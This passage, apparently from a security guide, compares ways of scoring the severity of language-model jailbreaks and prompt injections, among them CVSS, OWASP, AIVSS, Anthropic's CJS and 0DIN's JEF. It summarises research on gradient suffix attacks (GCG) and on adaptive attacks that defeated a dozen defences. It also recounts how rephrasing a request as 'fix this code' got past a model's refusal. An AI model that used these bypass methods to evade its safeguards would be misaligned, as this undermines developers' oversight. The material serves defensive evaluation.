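Each of the four components is an average of several ratings. The threat agent component covers the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and numbers. The vulnerability component covers how easy the weakness is to discover and exploit, how well known it is, and how likely the owner is to detect an attack. Technical impact covers the same three losses as CVSS, while business impact adds financial and reputational damage, breaches of legal duties and privacy violations.

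An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high. A matrix then combines the likelihood and impact levels into an overall rating. For example, low impact with high likelihood is rated Medium, and low impact with medium likelihood is rated Low.

This lets a tester record the harm that CVSS omits on product A. Suppose the tester rates technical impact at 0, reputational damage at 5, financial damage at 2, legal breaches at 1 and privacy at 0. The business impact averages 2 and the overall impact is 1, which is low. If M has a likelihood of 6.5 and S has a likelihood of 4.5, M rates Medium and S rates Low. Only the likelihood differs, so the client can see what would change if somebody published S.

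The method depends on many subjective ratings, and one of them is easy to reverse. The skill rating describes how capable the likely attackers are, so a higher number raises the likelihood. A tester who instead enters the skill an attack requires will make difficult attacks look more likely. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's ratings show the possible effect, with GCG receiving 7 for skill and DAN, a well-known handwritten role-play, receiving 4.

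### Four systems applied to 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether general scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks and prompt injections. They scored each one with CVSS, OWASP Risk Rating and two other systems.

DREAD averages five ratings out of 10: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) assigns one of four priorities instead of a number: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. The priority comes from a decision tree, with questions such as whether anyone is exploiting the weakness and whether an attacker can automate the attack.

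Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, generated the ratings. Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged their ratings. The table gives the scores for the two groups of jailbreaks.

| System | GCG | Eight white-box jailbreaks | Eight black-box jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS, as published | 7.5 | 6.9 to 8.5 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| CVSS, recalculated from the vectors | 7.5 | 6.9 to 8.5 | 3.7 to 8.2 |
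| DREAD | 7.8 | 5.8 to 7.8 | 6.6 to 7.8 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 3.6 | 1.9 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 3.8 |

SSVC put GCG and five of the other white-box jailbreaks in the immediate category, so it does little to help a client decide which of them to handle first.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan found little variation within most types of attack and concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for language models. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had the same attack vector. Attack complexity varied more than most other metrics, but testers dispute its meaning.

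The recalculated row differs because four of the 16 published CVSS scores for jailbreaks don't match their vectors. Two black-box attacks published at 7.2 should score 5.8, and a third published at 5.4 should score 3.7. One white-box attack has the same vector as GCG but was published at 7.1 instead of 7.5. After these corrections, the black-box scores vary considerably more than the published ones.

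Much of the remaining difference between the groups comes from inconsistent judgements about impact. In CVSS, GCG received a changed scope and a high loss of integrity, while DAN received an unchanged scope and a low loss of integrity. In OWASP Risk Rating, GCG scored 5 for confidentiality and 7 for integrity, while DAN scored 9 and 1. Both attacks make a model answer requests that it should refuse, so their methods don't explain why one was rated as mainly damaging integrity and the other confidentiality. With an unchanged scope and the same other CVSS values, GCG would have scored 6.5, which is Medium instead of High.

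The review process may also have affected the variation the study was meant to measure. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed several numbers. When a model misunderstood a metric, they questioned it until it revised its answer. They also tested the method on nine known software flaws. The models reproduced the official CVSS values exactly for seven, but those values were public and may have been in the models' training data.

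Low variation isn't good evidence that a scoring system is invalid. The attacks might really be similar in severity, and the sample made some similarities inevitable. All 56 attacks came from published work, so it is unsurprising that 53 had a proof of concept. More importantly, the study rated attacks without a specific product, so it could not capture how severity differs between products. CVSS scores for what could be the same jailbreak technique range from 0 to 10 across products A and C.

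Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that future scoring systems include success rates and account for repeated attempts. This would help with S on product A, but testers would first have to agree on a number of attempts and a judge.

### AIVSS and product C

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for what an AI agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. OWASP bases it on the idea that autonomy, tools and memory amplify the harm from an ordinary weakness. The formula is

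AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

B is the CVSS 4.0 base score, and OWASP warns against using a version 3.1 score instead. F is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects exploit maturity and is 1 for an attack already in use, 0.97 for a proof of concept and 0.5 for a theoretical weakness. M is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

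Version 4.0 gives product C a base score of 9.3 if the attack has low complexity and no special requirements, and causes high losses of confidentiality and integrity in only one system. The factor ratings below depend on further assumptions about how the invented agent works.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | The agent sends mail without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can only look up records and send mail |
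| Natural language | 1 | The text of an email directly influences its actions |
| Context | 0.5 | It responds to one narrow source, incoming mail |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The same email can lead to different actions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its actions but not all the reasons |
| Memory, changing identity, other agents, self-modification | 0 each | It has none of these |

The factors add up to 4.5. With a proof of concept and no mitigations, the calculation is

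9.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 9.6

The ten factors make little difference here because C's base score leaves only 0.7 points to add. Rating every factor at 0 would give 9.3 and every factor at 1 would give 10.0, both Critical. The mitigation rating matters much more. Partial mitigations reduce C's score to 8.0 and strong ones to 6.4. Strong mitigations cap any finding at 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

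A tester should look closely at any claim of strong mitigation, a term OWASP reserves for validated defences that work reliably in real conditions. A perplexity filter tested only against old, unadapted suffixes wouldn't qualify, because Boreiko and colleagues' adapted attacks got past one.

The formula can exaggerate severity at the low end of the scale. If a weakness in C caused no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, its base score would be 0, but the same factors would raise its AIVSS score to 4.4, or Medium. The added points come from the agent's characteristics, not from harm caused by the weakness. Before applying the formula, a tester should check that the weakness can make the agent use its tools.

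AIVSS also inherits the dispute over attack complexity. One of OWASP's worked examples rates a deepfake attack as high-complexity because it is technically difficult and takes a lot of resources. Another gives the same rating to an attack that requires knowledge of an agent's internal logic. Neither reason fits FIRST's definition in version 4.0, which concerns built-in security measures and assumes that the attacker already knows the target well. A tester following these examples would probably rate a computed suffix as high-complexity, but one following FIRST's wording might not.

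OWASP advises readers to compare severity bands instead of small differences between scores, and not to average scores across findings. C's 9.6 is therefore no more urgent than another agent's 9.3.

### Whether a jailbreak is a security bug

Scoring a jailbreak assumes that it is a vulnerability, and organisations can disagree about that. Promptfoo's *Adversarial Suffix Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of language model weaknesses, describes a method of generating suffixes with black-box access. It lists harmful content and leaks of sensitive information as possible effects but gives no severity rating. It has Promptfoo's own identifier rather than a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw. According to the entry, its evidence comes from the original paper, and no independent reproduction is documented.

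A catalogue can reasonably leave the severity blank because its compilers cannot know what a reader has connected to the model, but a penetration tester knows or can ask. On product C, a suffix that made the agent disclose customer records would be a security vulnerability under any of these systems, because it would give an outsider access to protected data. On product A, the shop could reasonably class S as a content safety problem and assign it to someone outside its security team.

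The supplier of A's model decides for itself which reports to accept as security bugs and which to reward. The shop should check the supplier's current rules before submitting S, and describe any effect beyond the harmful text. A rejection would mean only that S falls outside those rules. Visitors could still use the string on the shop's website, and the shop would still have to decide how to respond.

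## Scoring with scales made for jailbreaks

General scoring systems rate what the owner of a product could lose. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, also has to consider what criminals could gain, because a jailbreak might give them help they could not get elsewhere. Several organisations have therefore published scales specifically for jailbreaks. Two followed a dispute in June 2026, when a developer and the US government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was.

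### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

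The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used plain language to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage from The Atlantic in which Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, describes the report. She said that Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" when given deliberately insecure code, but complied when asked to "fix this code". Some manual steps followed.

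Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for defence. Anthropic's tests supported her view. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because it had reached only the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution.

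The case for alarm is based on what the underlying model can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises the government's concern that national security is at risk if the wrong people can jailbreak a frontier model into offensive work. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields, and notes that Russian criminals have already used jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Even if the Amazon researchers obtained nothing special, someone who takes this view can still worry that such a simple request got past the safeguards.

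Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the outputs in the report but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because other models only had to match the examples the researchers collected. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's distinctive abilities, but it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Moussouris also got her copy of the report from Anthropic, although she said the company was not paying her.

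Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and replies, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so either overrating or underrating a jailbreak does harm. Anthropic complained that there was no standard to help developers decide which findings to fix first or governments decide when to act.

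### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
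- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and so does one that is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

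Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak has a high capability gain if it helps people who already know how to attack computers, and it is easy to weaponize if the attacker needs little skill with language models.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or informational. Otherwise the scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other open findings.

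*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from near the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack already found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

Adding the scores gives the same total, 4, to a jailbreak that provides expert-level help but scores 0 on the other three axes and to one that scores 1 on every axis and takes an attacker barely beyond public tools. The scorer can correct this by raising the level of the more dangerous jailbreak, but then the result depends on judgement rather than the sum.

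The quality of the output affects the capability gain. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert can pick out the few that work, the attacker still needs that expertise. To claim a high capability gain for a suffix, a tester therefore needs somebody competent to check the whole reply, not just its compliant opening.

### A suffix and a conversation on Anthropic's axes

Suppose a tester finds two jailbreaks of a hypothetical frontier model, separate from the tests on products A and B. Both make the model write working exploits for the same small group of vulnerabilities. One is an unpublished suffix that works when pasted after the request. The other is a plain-language conversation that takes several messages and some adjustment.

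| Axis | Suffix, unpublished | Conversation | Suffix, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 | At least 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | At least 8 |

The suffix is easier to use but harder to find, so the conversation scores one point more. If somebody publishes the suffix, it gets the full score for discoverability, which is at least the 2 points the conversation received, so the suffix then has the higher total. Many more people can now attack the model, although the model itself has not changed. The two jailbreaks get different levels only if a boundary between levels falls between their totals.

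Anthropic's axes are clearer than CVSS about how to score the gradient search. Under CVSS, testers can disagree about whether the search makes an attack complex. On Anthropic's axes, testers score ease of weaponization as if the attacker already has the technique, so the work of finding a particular suffix counts only under discoverability.

The tester still has to decide what "the technique" is. If it is this suffix, the scores are those in the table. If it is the GCG method, discoverability is at least 2 because the method has been public since 2023, but ease of weaponization might fall to 0 because each attacker has to run a search. With scores of 2 and 0, the total is again 6. The higher discoverability score offsets the lower weaponization score, so the total is less sensitive to the title of the finding than a CVSS score is. Breadth could still change the total, since a new search might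 produce suffixes for other tasks.

The zero for discoverability can also be challenged. Anthropic's rule allows it because the tester has kept the suffix confidential, but another attacker doesn't need that exact string if an ordinary search would find one that works as well. A tester who found the suffix on the first attempt, using a small public model as the surrogate, could reasonably score it 1, for a total of 7, the same as the conversation. A 0 is easier to justify if the tester needed hundreds of searches. The finding should therefore record how many searches failed before one succeeded.

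### The Frontier Model Forum's rating

By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports a striking similarity to Anthropic's draft but no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write the framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

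The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks and scores them on four dimensions, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe its likelihood. The scorer adds the four scores to get a final rating from low to critical.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
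| Capability scope | One specific action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Very large spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The top score for capability gain means different things on the two scales. Anthropic reserves its 4 for expert-level help, while the Forum gives a 3 when a jailbreak makes the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. A jailbreak that removed every safeguard from a weak model could fit the Forum's description of a 3, but also its description of a 0 if the model could do nothing new. The comparison with existing tools should decide such a case, since, according to Tom's Hardware, the Forum treats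 capability gain as the most important dimension and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

An optimised suffix could get any score for ease of discovery. If the tester computed it on weights lent by the developer, it should score 0 because the tester had privileged access. A suffix computed on a downloaded surrogate needs no such access, and a search of the size that Zou and colleagues used does not require a data centre. That suffix should score above 0 unless the tester had to run a very large number of searches to find one that transferred. Once someone posts a suffix online, it scores 3.

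A jailbreak that the Forum scores as zero can still do harm. Tom's Hardware explains that owners should deal with such a jailbreak through their platform's policies and ordinary security ratings. Its example is a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic. An attacker can already buy that service on the black market, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better, even though the website still goes down and its owner has to respond.

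Both scales come from companies whose models they would be used to judge. Resilient Cyber warns that this creates a credibility problem and favors an independent host, such as OWASP's AIVSS project. Its author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. The Fable 5 episode gives the concern some weight, because Anthropic's own tests supplied much of the evidence that the jailbreak was minor.

### 0DIN's formula

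0DIN, a company that accepts jailbreaks for bounties, uses a scale that measures how well a technique works across models and subjects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula as

JEF = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

Each term runs from 0 to 1:

- **BV** is the share of tested vendors (companies that develop models) with at least one affected model. 0DIN caps the vendor count at five.
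- **BM** is the share of tested models that the jailbreak affects. The cap here is 31 models.
- **RT**, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works. It is 0 if nobody can adapt the jailbreak to another subject.
- **FD**, or fidelity, is the average quality of the output, taking account of how detailed, correct and plausible it is.

0DIN lists five standard tests. Two concern illegal drugs, one a nerve agent and one anthrax. The fifth measures how much of a passage from a Harry Potter novel the model reproduces. To qualify for a bounty, a jailbreak must produce output that scores at least 70% on a test, or 80% on the novel test. It must also affect at least one model outside three families that 0DIN considers too willing to ignore content policies. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven scoring modules that each rate a reply from 0 to 100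 for its prohibited content.

Suppose a universal suffix affects one of five vendors and two of ten models. It works on every subject, and the replies average 80% for fidelity. Its score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 6.2

A conversational jailbreak with the same reach and fidelity also scores 6.2, even if anyone could think of it in ten minutes while the suffix took a week to compute. The formula has no term for the effort of finding a jailbreak, and publishing the suffix would leave the score at 6.2. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI instead ranks models by the cost of finding a jailbreak for them.

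Reliability hardly affects the score either. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique affects seven of ten models and has an average fidelity of 80%. If the three unaffected models counted as zero, the average could not exceed 70%, so it presumably covers only successful replies. A suffix that works on 6% of attempts and a conversation that works on 40% could then receive the same score, as long as both count as affecting the model.

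Poor transfer lowers a suffix's score less than one might expect. A jailbreak that works on only one model of ten, from one vendor of five, can still score 6.65 if it covers every subject with perfect fidelity. Extending it to all the models and vendors would add 3.35 points. Retargetability and fidelity together contribute up to 6 points, so a tester who examines a single product can produce a fairly high score without any evidence of transfer.

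0DIN says that the score reflects how dangerous the outputs are, but fidelity measures their quality. A perfect copy of a passage from a novel contributes as much to the average as perfect instructions for a weapon. The formula also ignores whether people can get the output elsewhere, for example by buying the novel.

The three scales therefore reward different properties:

| Affects the score | CJS | Jailbreak Rating Framework | 0DIN |
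|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over other tools | Yes, and a zero ends the scoring | Yes, and it limits the rating | No |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of models and vendors | No | No | Yes |
| Effort to use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effort to find | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data and tools connected to the model | No | No | No |

A tester who quotes any of these scores has to name the scale, because totals from different scales cannot be converted into each other. A 6 from 0DIN, for example, is not equivalent to a total of 6 on Anthropic's axes.

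### Output that is available elsewhere

Anthropic and the Forum both use a counterfactual principle, which compares what an attacker can do with the jailbreak to what they could do without it. The harm that the jailbreak adds is, on average,

(p₁ − p₀) × H

where H is the harm of a successful attack, p₁ is the probability that the attacker succeeds with the jailbreak, and p₀ is the probability without it. If another tool works equally well, p₁ equals p₀, and the jailbreak adds nothing however large H is.

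Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool would have provided a large capability gain. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to discover, which raises the total and can raise the CJS level, but publishing what it produces can lower the level by reducing the capability gain to zero.

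The principle is defensible for the misuse of a frontier model. A developer has a limited number of people to investigate jailbreaks, and each new restriction inconveniences legitimate users, as the classifier for Fable 5 did. Blocking information that criminals can get from an ordinary scanner protects nobody and leaves less time to investigate a jailbreak that would give criminals something new.

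Almost any fact is available somewhere, so public availability alone should not make a jailbreak minor. Mitchell explains that Anthropic's scheme also counts a jailbreak as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. A model that turns six months of reading into an afternoon's work has therefore provided a gain, even if all the information in its answer is in a library.

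Estimating p₀ takes work. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with at least eight other models before calling the exploit demonstration unremarkable, and few penetration tests have the budget for that. The comparison also has to cover what the technique can produce in general, not just the examples in the report. A tester who has not made the comparison should leave the capability gain unscored, because a guessed zero would end the scoring.

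Any score also goes out of date. The release of a more capable open-weight model can remove the gain from many older jailbreaks, even if the models they were found on haven't changed. A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools and models used for comparison.

A more serious objection is that scoring one jailbreak at a time gives each developer an excuse to wait for the others. Suppose five models can each be jailbroken to write the same exploit, and no other tool can write it. Each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero, because if one developer fixed its model, the attacker could use another. But if all five fixed their models, the attacker would lose the capability. The Forum's instruction to handle jailbreaks that score zero through ordinary policies helps only if developers follow it. The objection is weaker if one of the five models is open-weight, since nobody can recall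 the copies already downloaded.

### Harm that falls on the client

The principle leads to a different result when the attacker wants something that belongs to one company. On product C, an attacker might want customer records that no scanner or altered model contains. Unless the company has another weakness that exposes them, p₀ is close to zero, and nearly all the harm of a successful attack comes from the jailbreak.

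Anthropic's axes do not capture this, because they compare an attacker's abilities with those of scanners, public exploit tools and other models. An email that persuades the agent to forward customer records need not contain or produce any hacking expertise, so it could score zero for capability gain while exposing every customer in the database. High scores on this axis are for expert-level help with an attack, which an address and order history do not provide, even if a scorer counts them as "information" the attacker did not have before.

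Resilient Cyber makes a similar criticism. The same jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer service chatbot and in an agent that can act on a company's live systems, so a useful rating has to include the data the model can reach and the actions it can take. Its author doubts that most organisations will add this information, because most never adjusted CVSS base scores to their own circumstances. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft also judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone.

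The main harm on product A is to the shop's reputation, and customers will not be reassured that an altered open-weight model could have written the same text. Both cyber scales also do not cover insults, hateful text or leaks of the chatbot's private instructions. Anthropic excludes such leaks because it does not consider them a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own chatbot's instructions, but a shop that has put confidential prices in its instructions could reasonably disagree. Product A needs a measure that includes reputation, such as OWASP Risk Rating.

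For Product B, a misuse score can differ greatly from the test results. Suffix S worked in 45 of 50 attempts, but it gives almost no capability gain to an attacker who only wants text and can alter the public copy of the model. If the attack also exposed the company's documents, the tester would have to rate that loss separately.

For the client, the counterfactual question is whether an attacker could do the same harm to this company by another route. If a misconfigured mail server already lets strangers read C's customer records, the jailbreak may add little until the company repairs the server. That is a reason to report the two weaknesses together, but not to score either at zero. The company controls both, so it can act on them without waiting for anyone else.

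A CJS level can still be useful in a client's report if the product gives outsiders access to a frontier model. A visitor to product A might use the shop's chatbot to get help with a cyberattack, at the shop's expense. The tester should then rate the shop's own losses and suggest a CJS level for the supplier, which can investigate the model.

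## What a gradient result says about worst-case robustness

Severity scales rate the damage a particular jailbreak could do. A gradient result may also be evidence about the model itself, because it shows what a search with full access to the weights found. Such a search can miss attacks that exist, so a successful search is much more informative to the client than a failed one.

### The worst case and its lower bound

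Worst-case robustness depends on the most successful attack possible within stated limits, whether or not anyone has discovered it. Let X be the set of inputs an attacker may submit, such as one request followed by any 20 tokens. Let k be the attacker's budget, such as a number of queries or an amount of computation. If r(a) is the success rate of attack a, the worst case is

W(X, k) = the maximum of r(a) over all attacks a that use inputs from X and cost at most k

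A robust product has a low W. Nobody can try every attack, but the success rate of any single attack is a lower bound on W. On product B, suffix S worked in 45 of 50 attempts, with an interval from 79% to 96%, so W for that request is probably at least 79%. If the search had found nothing, the lower bound would have stayed at zero.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) studies the gap between worst-case and measured results in image classifiers, which it calls "obscurity to an adversary". A model with high obscurity makes errors on many inputs that the tester's attack fails to find. In its original evaluation, the PixelDefend defence kept accuracy at 75% under attack. A stronger attack reduced it to below 10%, so most of the apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack.

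An upper bound on W requires a proof that covers every input in X. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives such proofs for safety detectors, which classify requests as harmful or harmless. The proofs apply when software randomly replaces some of a request's tokens before the detector processes it. On average, they cover changes to about two tokens anywhere in the request for a detector based on GPT-4o, and a suffix of about six tokens for one based on Llama-3-8B. A typical GCG suffix has 20 tokens, which exceeds both limits.

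### The case for testing with gradients

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, because secrets leak. A gradient search tests a model under this assumption by using its weights. If the search fails, an attacker with only a chat window should find the task even harder. The search is also automated, so the model's owner can repeat it on the next version and compare the results. Human testers' results are harder to compare because the testers learn and change tactics between versions.

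This argument holds only if the search uses its access well, gives similar results when repeated, and measures something close to a harmful answer.

### Searches that stall on weak models

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image-classifier defences that claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are of little use to a search even though the inputs that cause errors still exist. This can happen in several ways:

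- A step such as rounding has no useful gradient.
- Random changes to the input make the gradient different on each run.
- A very long chain of computation can make the gradient vanish or grow out of control.

Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations, averaged gradients over many random draws, and reformulated the long computations. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

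They also list signs that a search has stalled. One is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box attack. Someone with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so a lower white-box success rate means the white-box search missed something. Another is that success does not rise when the attacker may change more of the input.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a language model. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter, using the same 50 harmful requests and three random seeds, which determine the search's random choices. Each search ran for up to 100 rounds. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

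| Search | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token swaps chosen without gradients | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| The same, but with gradients | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| The same, but run on the model without its filter | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| The same, but with tokens split differently in the search and the test | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| The same, but with an identical starting suffix for every request | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |

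The defended model was the same in every row, so the differences in success rate come entirely from the search. Chen and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which may exaggerate all the rates. A tester who ran the gradient search with only one seed could have reported 82% or 4%, depending on the seed. A longer search of up to 500 rounds, without gradients, reached 99.3%.

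Defences that randomly alter the input make a failed search even harder to interpret. The same attack succeeded on only 12% to 38% of requests against such defences, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness hampered the search and the model was still vulnerable. They point out that a suffix asking for a refusal and an explanation of the danger could make a detector classify a harmful request as harmless. With that suffix, the model would probably also give a harmless answer, so the example shows how the detector could fail but not that the whole product could.

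### Most possible suffixes remain untested

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes. A full GCG run with Zou and colleagues' settings evaluates about 256,000 of them, so its result can depend heavily on the suffix it starts from.

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) tested SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. They used standard GCG to compute one universal suffix for a defended version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The suffix failed on all 198 test prompts, and a longer search did no better.

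They then ran GCG on a series of copies saved during the defence training, starting each search from the suffix found on the previous copy. The resulting suffix worked on 75.3% of the same 198 prompts. The Wilson interval for the failed suffix runs from 0% to 1.9%, but it describes only that suffix.

An outsider wouldn't have the saved copies, so Yang and colleagues made substitutes by blending the weights of the original and defended models, both of which an attacker could obtain. They used these substitutes to compute a separate suffix for each of 20 prompts, and 90% of the attacks succeeded.

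Better search methods can also make more attacks succeed without a larger computing budget. *Claudini* (2026) reports attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that screens requests for other models. The best existing gradient-based method got 48% of 40 harmful requests past it, while a new one got 80%. A model that passed last year's test could therefore fail this year's, even with the same weights and amount of computation.

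### A low loss and a harmful answer

GCG's loss rewards a compliant opening, even if the answer that follows isn't harmful. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a similar mismatch, in which an attack maximizes a classifier's loss but the classifier still answers correctly.

The *Claudini* experiments show that a lower loss can also come with a lower success rate. One method reached a loss of 0.01 on the request used in its search but succeeded on only 30% of the other requests. Another had a loss of 0.30 and succeeded on 75%. The first method's suffix was probably too specialised to the request used in its search.

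The loss can also underestimate a weakness. If a new model version started every reply by restating the question, "Sure, here is" would be an unlikely opening even if the model went on to give harmful instructions. The search would then do worse because its target opening no longer matched how the model starts its replies.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero, often after testing only a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using four approaches:

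- **Gradients:** they ran GCG.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model proposed attacks, received a score for each, and was trained to produce more like the successful ones.
- **Search:** a language model repeatedly rewrote promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. A range covers four underlying models.

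| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | 47% to 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 69% to 100% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
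| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text | Search | 81% to 94% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Search | 75% to 99% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Search | 49% to 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Search | 56% to 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
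| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 71% to 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The lowest figure in every range comes from GPT-5 Mini, which the search beat 75% of the time without any added defence, so some of the apparent protection comes from the model.

The study by Nasr and colleagues provides little evidence about how gradient attacks compare with other methods. They tried GCG only on RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. They still call gradient attacks "unreliable" and recommend methods that work directly with text. They chose the attack they expected to work best for each defence, so the results for the other 11 defences are not evidence that gradient attacks would have failed.

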